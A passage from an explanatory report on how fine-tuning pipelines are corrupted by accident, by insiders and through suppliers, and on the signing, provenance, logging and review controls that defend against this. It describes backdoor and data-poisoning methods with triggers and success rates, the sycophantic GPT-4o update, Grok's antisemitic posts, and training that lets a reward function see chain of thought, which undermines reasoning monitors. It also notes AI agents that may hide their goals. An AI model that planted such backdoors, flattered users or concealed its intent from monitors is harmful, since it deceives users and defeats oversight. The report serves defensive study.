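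The leading explanation is that training strengthens a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Code with undisclosed security holes suggests a malicious author, unless it was written for a course, in which case it suggests a teacher. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million in this case. The strongest feature they found was a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of persona directions throughout tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they test what happens when the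 suspected cause is changed.

Other explanations could be true at the same time. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that a broadly bad disposition is easier to reach through training than a narrow bad habit. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also loses some of its ability to keep different characters apart.

Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by tuning on insecure code, as far as their 44 test questions could measure it. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that later harmless tuning, or diluting the bad data with good, can hide the problem from general tests while prompts that resemble the original training data still bring it out. A tuning mistake can therefore leave a model with something very like a backdoor, even though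 nobody designed one.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had released on 24 and 25 April. The update was meant to make better use of feedback, but the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is more specific and useful.

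According to that account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point below an honest one on the main signal and two points above it on user clicks. If clicks have weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by

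2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

At w = 0.2 flattery trails by 0.4, and at w = 0.4 it leads by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the earlier formula for the optimal model implies that training would divide the odds of flattery by about 55 in the first case and multiply them by about seven in the second. Small changes by several engineers can together raise w enough to put flattery ahead.

OpenAI's launch tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. None measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The model scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as might be expected of a model that flatters. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but managers weighed their doubts against the positive results and launched the model. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

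By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a rollback to the earlier model that took about a day. The company then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat doubts about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. The second promise matters more, because a new test covers only the fault that has already happened.

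### Grok in July 2025

xAI traced its July failure to a code change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code on which the Grok account on X depended brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account.

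To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. They identified three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One was an instruction to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have approved all three, but a model following them in a thread full of extremist posts would join in.

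The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. If it is right, the error was comparatively easy to find, because developers can delete a sentence from a prompt and rerun the test, which they can't do with a model's weights.

After the unauthorised edit in May, xAI had promised checks to stop anyone from changing the prompt without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked what those checks were and whether tests before either update had shown warning signs. The checks may not have applied to an update of the code that assembles the prompt.

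### Errors disclosed in 2026

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a training error that Anthropic disclosed. In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the reward function received the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Developers try to keep this text out of the scoring because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which monitors can't rely on to reveal bad intentions. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, much smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward function.

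Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. For the smaller error, which affected under 0.01% of samples, the chance is below 1%. Redwood says it is guessing about what went wrong inside the company, but it plausibly suggests that many groups built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking this property in all of them.

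Sometimes a model's behavior gets worse and no one identifies an error as the cause. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that some replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai and said it was working on a fix in training. Until then, other products built on the same weights need their own safeguard.

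### How far intent matters

Karlsen and Eilertsen define poisoning as the "intentional or unintentional" introduction of malicious or biased data. This definition is sensible for people who use the model, since the tuner's motive does not alter the weights. Intent still affects what the tuner does before and after introducing the data.

A malicious insider who wants to hide a harmful change can make it look like accidental damage. Qi and colleagues warned that an attacker could deliberately choose the harmless datasets that most weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses with harmless answers, and examines when training on these pairs also weakens the refusal of harmful requests. An honest team trying to make a model less overcautious would build the same dataset, so nobody could tell from the file alone whether its maker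 was malicious.

Careless errors recur, as Anthropic's did, until somebody changes the process. A check designed for a particular error will usually stop it, but a saboteur blocked by that check can look for another route.

The law also treats deliberate and careless harm differently. Criminal charges for damaging data or systems generally require intent or at least recklessness, and the Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes went to prison for a deliberate act. ByteDance sued its former intern for damages. An employee who loads the wrong file would more often face retraining or dismissal, though the employer may still be liable to the people harmed. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high-school students that loses its safeguards during tuning without anyone noticing. Companies have a reason not to punish honest mistakes too severely, because frightened employees will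 hide them, and concealment then becomes much weaker evidence that someone acted deliberately.

An investigator who suspects sabotage can set out the reasoning as

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | mistake).

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 harmful changes is deliberate. Evidence ten times as likely under sabotage as under a mistake then raises the probability of sabotage to only 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to 67%. A skipped review is weaker evidence than this because busy, honest people skip reviews too, while deleted logs are stronger evidence than a skipped review.

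Matching pairs of training examples, in which a harmful request is answered if it includes a certain phrase and refused if it doesn't, are hard to explain as an accident. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo by tuning it on 100 harmful requests that ended in three "magic words" and received harmful answers, and 100 that lacked the words and received refusals. The tuned model gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of requests without the words and 63.3% of those with them. Accidental misalignment can also depend on a condition, but the condition tends to resemble the training task, such as a request for code. An arbitrary phrase with no use in the task suggests that someone chose it deliberately.

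The wording of a change can also suggest whether harm was intended. The May edit to Grok's prompt prescribed a specific answer on a political topic, whereas the July instructions were general and had been used before. Records of what the person knew help too. An engineer who tuned five versions, measured refusals in all of them, chose the worst and reported only its task accuracy would look suspicious. But knowledge of a risk does not prove a wish to cause harm. OpenAI's managers had heard their testers' doubts and had an ordinary commercial reason to go ahead.

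If the team has kept the data, code and settings from a tuning run, it can repeat the run. If the harm returns every time, something in those records causes it, and investigators can search them for the source. The team would need several runs to rule out chance, but harm that never returns may mean that somebody intervened in a way the records don't show.

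## How an insider differs from an outside attacker

An outsider can interfere with tuning without a staff account. Most organisations that tune a model install other people's software, and many also download weights or buy examples and ratings. Researchers have shown that corrupting one of these can alter the finished model. In the supply-chain attacks of 2026, however, attackers took passwords, keys and documents, and nobody has publicly reported an altered model.

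### Attacks through suppliers

Developers share adapters freely on sites such as Hugging Face, which makes adapters a convenient way to distribute an attack. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS 2025) examines what the publisher of a malicious adapter could do. This attacker has no access to the victim's prompts or software. The attacker trains the adapter on a single consumer graphics card, publishes it, and hopes it performs some task well enough that people download it.

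An attacker without good training data can borrow somebody else's work. Dong and colleagues first over-poisoned an adapter, training it so hard on the trigger that it could also produce the attacker's text in reply to ordinary questions. They then added it to a popular, harmless adapter, so that the model computed with

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where B₁A₁ is the over-poisoned adapter and B₂A₂ the harmless one. The combination kept the harmless adapter's skills and largely suppressed the misfires. On questions without the trigger, the attacker's text appeared in at most 0.4% of answers.

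One test used an agent built on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and loaded with such a combination. The trigger was a request to download and install a code editor, which another model had reworded in 100 ways. At the strongest setting, the agent fetched and ran the attacker's script in 86% of cases, and it never produced the command to do so in response to 100 unrelated requests. At two weaker settings, it ran the script 28% and 23% of the time. The same method failed to make an agent send phishing emails.

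The publisher of an adapter does not know which version of the model a victim will use. Dong and colleagues combined their adapters with four fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which the answer contained the attacker's link.

| Version | Ordinary poisoning, 7B | Over-poisoning, 7B | Ordinary poisoning, 33B | Over-poisoning, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
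| Guanaco | 0% | 97.7% | 26.5% | 99.6% |
| Vicuna | 1.0% | 79.9% | 38.0% | 99.8% |
| Alpaca | 0.2% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
| LongForm | 0.2% | 98.7% | 81.3% | 100% |

Ordinary poisoning often failed when the adapter was used on a model other than the one the attacker had trained it for, while over-poisoning nearly always still worked. The models are now old, and all four versions descend from the same base, so the result is weak evidence of how an adapter would behave on an unrelated model.

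A company that sells training examples has less control because it does not train the model. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker limited to this role. The provider writes a small part of the tuning data but cannot choose the model's design, the training settings or the prompts the finished model will receive. Since the provider cannot type the trigger, it helps to choose one that users will supply on their own. Liu and colleagues chose emotional tone.

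Researchers had a language model rewrite 364 of about 36,400 instructions in an emotional style, and paired each rewritten instruction with the same answer. Four models with 7 billion parameters then gave that answer to more than 99% of emotional requests. When the researchers restated these requests neutrally, the rate fell to zero. Four further passes of tuning on clean data lowered the rate for emotional requests only to 94% in Llama 2 and 90% in Vicuna. A company would soon hear about a chatbot that gave every angry customer the same reply, so an attacker would want subtler behaviour. Experiments with agents suggest that subtler behaviour takes more examples.

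Software suppliers can reach further, because their code runs on the training machines. On 30 April 2026, the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library that manages the training loop, announced that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), a copy of their advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes behaviour "consistent with a credential harvesting mechanism". The maintainers were still looking for the root cause when they last updated the text on 12 May.

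Attackers had compromised LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call many language models, five weeks earlier. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions were on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They contained code to collect passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. The company believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own code. The attackers then uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process, and never changed the public source code.

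The victims included Mercor, which recruits experts to help OpenAI and others train their models. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks online attacks, counted it as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being hit by the campaign. If LiteLLM's account is right, the attackers went from a security scanner to a software tool, then to a supplier of tuning data.

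It is less certain what the thieves took from Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data and posted samples, including internal messages and videos of contractors working with Mercor's AI systems. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor had not confirmed the material was genuine. Meta paused its work with the company. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites Wired's reporting that the thieves may have obtained details of how leading developers train their models.

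### Stealing data and altering a model

Theft does not change the model, so although the owner loses a secret, they can replace the stolen keys and keep using the same weights. If an attacker has altered the weights, replacing the keys does not repair them, and the owner must find the last good copy or train again.

Attackers can also use what they steal to alter a model. A stolen key may let an outsider overwrite a checkpoint or edit a training file. An attacker could learn from stolen rater instructions what kind of false label a reviewer is likely to accept. Whoever put a credential stealer into PyTorch Lightning could instead have added code that adds poisoned examples to each batch. The maintainers' advice to users covers credentials, systems and logs, but a team that trained a model with an affected version would be wise to check the model too, even though there is no sign that the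 attackers were interested in it.

### Six points of comparison

An insider starts with permitted access, while an outsider has to break in or get somebody to install, buy or download something. But an insider cannot always change more than an outsider can. A rater on the payroll can change only their own labels, whereas a person who controls a training library can change code that runs at every step of other people's training. The insider's advantage is access to things that suppliers seldom touch, such as the reward function, the private test set and the list of adapters in production.

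Insiders also know which base model the team will use, what the filters remove and which training stages come later. This knowledge can determine whether an attack works. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean preference training almost disabled a backdoor from the previous stage, so someone who knows the order of the stages can poison the last one. The knowledge may matter less for a simple behaviour. Liu and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of a news-classification dataset, and their emotional trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time in all seven models they tried. However, they used the same ordinary training settings throughout and do not claim that the attack would survive extreme ones.

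An attacker who sees test results can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tuning engineer who can launch runs and read the evaluations can repeat an attack and discard the failures. This helps because luck alone can decide whether an attack works, as the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues showed. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. A data provider delivers a file and may never learn what became of it. If the finished model is public, the provider can test the trigger on it and adjust the next delivery, though that may mean waiting months for another release.

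Not every insider has this advantage, and some outsiders share it. Contractors who write examples rarely see test results. An outsider who publishes an adapter can train and test it as often as they like, and would naturally publish the version that ran the script 86% of the time. But they cannot test how it will do in a particular company's private evaluation.

The ability to alter records varies just as much. An outsider can lie about their own product, for instance by inventing a source for a dataset. An evaluator can change the developer's reported test scores, and an administrator may be able to delete logs. Insiders often don't need to falsify anything, because their actions look like ordinary work. For example, an accurate log entry of a tuning engineer editing a training configuration looks routine.

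Once a company discovers harm, it can usually identify an insider more easily than an outside attacker, because it has a short list of people with access, knows their names and addresses, and may have them on camera. OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested an engineer nine days later. The criminal complaint relies on office video of him near the room and on a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second device, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

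The investigation of TeamPCP, the group that police link to the March attack on LiteLLM, took longer. Australian police began investigating in April 2026 and arrested two alleged members on 26 August, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile. The makers of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program from 2025 that TeamPCP copied, remain unknown.

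The comparison makes defending a tuning pipeline look slightly easier than it is, because a microphone behind a television is clearly deliberate, while a wrong label or an odd learning rate may be an accident. A company's main difficulty with an insider is often realising that there is anyone to look for.

An outside attacker can harm far more organisations than an insider, who usually harms one. Australian police estimate that the TeamPCP campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a higher figure for LiteLLM alone, but it counts organisations whose credentials the malicious versions may have exposed, which is a looser test than a confirmed intrusion.

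Counting the organisations an attacker can reach, though, understates what some insiders can do. A tuning engineer at a large developer works on a model that may serve hundreds of millions of people, and other companies build products on it. An outsider who reaches a thousand firms may find that only a few of them tune models. Reaching many firms is a great advantage for theft, because every stolen key has some value, but for altering models, access to a thousand laptops may matter less than one well-placed person at the right company.

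### Cases between insider and outsider

Stolen credentials give an outsider an insider's permissions. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, to what amounts to a careless insider. In May, somebody at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's platform for AI agents. Colleagues noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

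An attacker used it on 10 October. The company had given the platform an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of its account, so that agents could propose code changes. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second form of identification because it treated the token as having already passed that check. The attacker also used this access to steal tokens from two engineers.

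The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release software fetch a package from a malicious repository. Only a few people could approve that change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule the same week so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway, and thinks the attacker used separate identities to avoid drawing attention in the audit logs.

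On most of the six points, this attacker had become an insider. The logs correctly showed which accounts had acted but gave the wrong impression of who had used them, so honest engineers could have come under suspicion first. The attacker still lacked an insider's knowledge and took eleven days to get from the stolen key to a malicious release. The number of victims was still on the scale of an outside attack. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) quotes the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the package. Downloads include repeated automatic installations, and by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

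Unlike a stolen token, a planted or coerced employee can explain an odd change to a reviewer, hear in a meeting that a filter is about to change, and keep their access when the company replaces its passwords. An outside sponsor can design the attack and test it elsewhere, so the employee may need little skill. The employee bears most of the risk of arrest, and the sponsor may live in another country. Outsiders were often involved in the Carnegie Mellon cases, so investigators have reason to look beyond the person whose account made the change.

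CISA's definition of an insider covers vendors, so it includes a dishonest employee of a supplier even though the developer doesn't employ that person. Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, the executive's new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). The suit concerns business secrets, but staff at labelling firms also handle the examples and ratings used in tuning.

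A malicious employee of a data supplier would be better placed than the isolated provider Liu and colleagues imagined. They can read the client's instructions to raters, and if the client rejects a batch and explains why, they can correct the next one. Their employer keeps the record of who wrote each example, and the client may see only the firm's name. Mercor supplies data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so one employee of a similar firm could conceivably reach several leading developers, which would be hard for an employee of any one of those developers.

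An AI agent that tunes models with staff permissions may itself do harm, without any thief or sponsor behind it. A RUSI commentary argues that organisations should treat such agents much like human insiders, with checks before they grant access and monitoring afterwards, and expects AI insiders to be harder to find than people. It cites research which found that some models can act deceptively while hiding their goals, but concedes that few real cases had come to light by 2025. It also suggests that criminals or hostile states could subvert an agent from outside, gaining an insider's access without recruiting anyone. That access can be wider than the agent's task requires. On LiteLLM's agent platform, agents only had to propose code changes, but the token they used gave control of every repository. If many companies used the same model as an agent, a harmful tendency in that model could also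 affect far more organisations than a human insider usually does.

### What the public record shows

The best-known prosecutions of AI-company insiders concern secrets. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 is charged with intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng, and OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights or source code. The closest exception is the Beijing engineer who was imprisoned for deleting files, but he destroyed models and did not alter any. ByteDance sued its former intern in civil court.

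This may be partly because theft is easier to prosecute. Laws on trade secrets are well established, investigators can match a copied file with the original, and the thief often has a new employer or a start-up that stands to gain. To prove that somebody corrupted a model, prosecutors would have to show that a particular change made the model worse and that the person intended this. Companies may also prefer to dismiss an employee quietly rather than tell customers that their product was unsafe.

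The absence of public cases is decent evidence against frequent crude sabotage but poor evidence about careful sabotage, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose a company notices a well-hidden alteration 10% of the time, goes to the police in 30% of the cases it notices, and sees a public prosecution in 30% of those. Each incident then has a 0.9% chance of becoming a public case, and there is about a 40% chance that a hundred incidents would produce none. If companies notice crude sabotage half the time and the other rates stay the same, the chance per incident is 4.5%, and the chance that a hundred incidents would produce no public case is only 1%.

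Insiders may have little reason to alter models, so the lack of recorded cases should not be treated as a sign of hidden attacks. The behavior of outsiders suggests this, since they have had the opportunity to alter models and used it for something else. In October 2026, LiteLLM's attacker controlled all of the company's repositories and looked mainly for keys to paid AI services. Within about four and a half hours of the malicious upload, somebody was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run, apparently at the victims' expense. Dong and colleagues, following a recommendation from Hugging Face, searched a vulnerability-reporting platform and also found no Trojan adapters. People who want money can sell a key the same day, whereas a backdoor makes money only if a particular model reaches a particular user. That reasoning does not apply to a government or an executive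 who wants lasting influence over what a model does, and such an attacker would also try hardest to avoid detection.

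## Limiting and recording what one person can change

A company can arrange its tuning so that nobody changes a model alone and every change leaves a record that the person who made it cannot erase. Software companies developed most of the tools for this before language models existed, largely to stop outsiders from tampering with files. They are less effective against a colleague who has permission to change those files.

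A bank tunes an open model to help its programmers, using an approved dataset of 50,000 examples. The engineer who runs the training adds 1,000 more, in which any request that mentions the bank's payment system gets code with a subtle security hole. Pallakonda and colleagues needed about that many examples to make an agent run a hidden command. The engineer trains an adapter on the enlarged dataset, then signs the adapter and passes it on for release.

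### Signing

To sign a file, a program computes the file's digest h, also known as its hash, and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds:

h = H(file), s = Sign(private key, h).

Before loading the adapter, the bank's serving software recomputes the digest and uses the engineer's public key, which anyone may know, to check that the signature s matches it. If even one bit has changed since the engineer signed the file, the check fails and the software refuses to load it. To pass off a different file, an attacker would need one with the same digest, and finding it would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a 256-bit digest, far more than any computer could make.

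A model usually consists of several files. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that it also needs a tokenizer (which cuts text into fragments), configuration files and code to run it, and that a change to any of these can alter its behaviour. The bank should therefore sign a list with the digest of every file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for such signatures in 2025. Datasets need similar care because some contain only web addresses, and the content at an address can change after somebody approves the dataset. OWASP recommends checking a digest for each entry.

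The poisoned adapter passes the bank's signature check because the engineer was authorised to sign it and nobody has altered it since. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved this exact file, but it doesn't show what data the adapter was trained on or what the signer intended. The signature would help an investigator later, since the engineer could deny approving the file only by claiming that somebody had stolen the key.

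A signature can provide more assurance if the engineer does not hold the signing key. The bank could give the key to an automated service that signs an adapter only after checking how it was made. This check requires a trustworthy record of the training.

### Provenance records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, sets out what such a record should contain for ordinary software. For each build (the process that turns source code into a finished program), the record gives the digest of the result, the version of the code, the other inputs and the system that ran the build. SLSA's build levels differ in how hard the record is to fake. At level 1 a record only has to exist, so the engineer could write a false one. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates each job and keeps the signing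 key from the people whose code it runs.

For the bank's training run, a level 3 record would list the digests of the base model and the dataset, the version of the training code, the settings and the account that started the job. The enlarged dataset has a different digest from the approved one. If the bank releases only adapters that the service built from approved inputs, it will automatically reject the adapter trained on the enlarged dataset. It will also reject an adapter that the engineer trained on a private machine, because it has no valid record. The rule works only if someone other than the engineer approves the datasets.

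A bill of materials for a model is a simpler document that lists its components, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries. Once the bank discovers the 1,000 examples, it can search these lists for every other model that used the same dataset, though the lists would not have stopped the engineer.

Banerjee and Aarne propose much more detailed records for frontier models. They would log every filter and transformation applied to the data, and record which model generated each synthetic example, because of the risk of subliminal learning. They also consider saving the weights, gradients, settings, random seeds and data batch at every training step, but expect this to cause major storage bottlenecks. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the weights take 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the running averages the training program keeps for each weight typically take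 another 256. Saving both at each of 10,000 steps would fill 3.2 million gigabytes. Saving only a 32-byte digest of both at each step would take 320 kilobytes in total, but a digest is useful only to somebody who can recreate the weights and compare.

### Tamper-evident logs

An engineer who can edit the dataset may also be able to edit the log that recorded it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a digest that depends on all the earlier entries:

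hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Suppose entry 40 records that the engineer added 1,000 rows. If the engineer deletes that entry, the digest stored with entry 41 will no longer match the entries before it, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

A log administrator could delete entry 40 and recompute every later digest so that the chain is still consistent. To prevent this, somebody outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of a recent digest. If the bank's auditors receive one every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch. An auditor can check that a log of a million entries contains a particular one with only about 20 digests if they are arranged as a tree. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest write-once storage hardware.

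These methods protect only what the log contains. They cannot supply an entry the software never wrote or correct a false description the engineer typed in. In the bank's case, the log is complete and accurate, but an added batch of training data looks like routine work, so the entry may go unread until something goes wrong.

### Two-person approval and separation of duties

Two-person approval means that a second person must agree to an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, describes a version in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees who need access give a reason, and a colleague grants them access for a limited time. The company said that even young AI labs without a large firm's resources could do this.

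Requiring a colleague to approve access would not stop the bank's engineer, who has a good reason to use the training system. The colleague would approve the request without learning anything about the 1,000 examples. Somebody also has to approve the change to the data.

Separation of duties gives different steps to different people, so nobody can complete the process alone. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying system prompts, preference data, reward functions and agent configurations. It also suggests keeping data in separate areas, so people who only need to read it cannot change it. The bank's engineer could then train on the approved dataset but would have to submit any additions to a colleague.

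Comparing a changed dataset with the approved version makes the reviewer's work much easier. Suppose an engineer adds 1,000 poisoned rows, all about the payment system. A random sample of 500 rows from the enlarged dataset would include about ten of them, scattered among ordinary ones, while a comparison would show exactly the 1,000 new rows. However, a careful engineer would hide the poisoned rows in a large batch of legitimate additions, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the security hole in them.

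Let c be the chance that the reviewer is an accomplice and m the chance that an honest reviewer misses the problem. The poisoned examples get through with probability

c + (1 − c)m.

If one of 50 possible reviewers is an accomplice and the bank picks the reviewer at random, the chance of picking the accomplice (c) is 2%. If an honest reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a harmful change (m), the change has about a 31% chance of passing review, nearly all of it due to honest mistakes. If the engineer may choose the reviewer, c rises to 100%. Random assignment is therefore an easy defence against collusion, but the bank would gain more by giving reviewers enough time and the right expertise.

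Even honest reviewers miss problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in training longer.

Approval also depends on the company knowing who is giving it. In LiteLLM's October breach, one outsider used two stolen tokens to do what would otherwise have taken two dishonest employees. Requiring each approver to use a physical key makes this harder, provided that nobody can turn off the requirement with a stolen token.

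### Repeating a tuning run

A second team can check whether the record of inputs is true and complete by repeating the training from it and comparing the result with the adapter that the engineer delivered. The two adapters should differ if the engineer declared the approved dataset but trained on the enlarged one. This check does not show whether the inputs are harmless, because if the record lists the enlarged dataset, the second run will reproduce the poison and the adapters will agree.

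The comparison would be easy if training always gave the same result, since the team would need to compare only two digests. In practice the order of arithmetic operations affects the result. A computer that stores numbers in the common 32-bit format gives

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1,

because near 10⁸ it can represent only every eighth whole number, and the added 1 disappears in rounding. Graphics processors add up many thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. It can also change with the number of processors or the version of a software library. Each training step starts from the previous one's result, so small differences can grow. If every step magnified a difference of one part in ten million by 1%, it would be as large as the weights themselves after about 1,600 steps.

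Even without tampering, two runs can thus produce different digests, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone changed the data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. The team could instead repeat the run several times and check whether the engineer's adapter differs from the resulting adapters more than they differ from one another. Training loss would be a poor measure for this comparison, since Pallakonda and colleagues found that it didn't indicate how well a backdoor worked.

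Developers can make a training run easier to repeat by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the hardware and the software, and by using slower routines that always add numbers in the same order. They can also save checkpoints at intervals and have an auditor repeat only a few stretches, each from its saved checkpoint, so that rounding differences have little time to grow. Yonadav Shavit developed a related idea in 2023 for checking whether companies obey rules on large training runs. If the bank divided its run into 100 stretches, each would contain about ten of the poisoned examples, so any stretch the auditor picked would have used data missing from the approved dataset. However, the effect of ten examples among 510 might be hard to distinguish from the remaining noise.

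Repeating an adapter run may take only hours. For a model like Olmo 3, whose tuning took about nine days, repeating the full run would cost nearly as much as the original.

### What an accomplice could defeat

The table follows the bank's engineer through each control.

| Control | The engineer acts alone | Who could help defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with the engineer's own key | The adapter passes | No help needed |
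| Provenance record from a separate build service | The record shows an unapproved dataset, and the release rule blocks the adapter | Whoever approves datasets, or an administrator of the service |
| Tamper-evident log | The entry survives, but somebody has to read it | The log administrator together with whoever keeps the outside copy of the digest |
| Review of changes to the data | A competent reviewer may spot the security holes | The reviewer |
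| Repeated run | Exposes secret data, but reproduces any poison listed in the record | Whoever repeats the run |

An engineer acting alone would have to get the examples past either a reviewer or the build service. With an accomplice who approves datasets, the engineer could get the enlarged file onto the approved list, and the signature, provenance record and repeated run would then show nothing wrong. Collusion makes the attack easier but exposes more people if someone discovers it, because the log would still contain both names. An executive could do much the same by ordering an exception, so outside copies of the log should go to someone who does not report to that executive.

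### Four approaches and RAND's security levels

Banerjee and Aarne wrote their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They group the defences into four approaches, which would affect the bank's adapter at different points:

- Infrastructure security limits and records who can change data and weights. It includes the controls described above and could stop the adapter before release.
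- Data auditing checks where training examples came from and searches them for poison.
- Model auditing tests the finished adapter for hidden behaviour.
- AI control assumes that the adapter may be compromised anyway, and would scan the code it writes or limit what it can do.

They consider all four significantly underdeveloped, AI control most of all. Their proposals include two ways to protect the filters that screen training data. A developer could plant known bad examples to check that nobody has weakened a filter, and could split the filter's design among several teams so that no insider knows all of it. They admit that splitting the design would slow the work and concentrate power in the few people who know the whole design.

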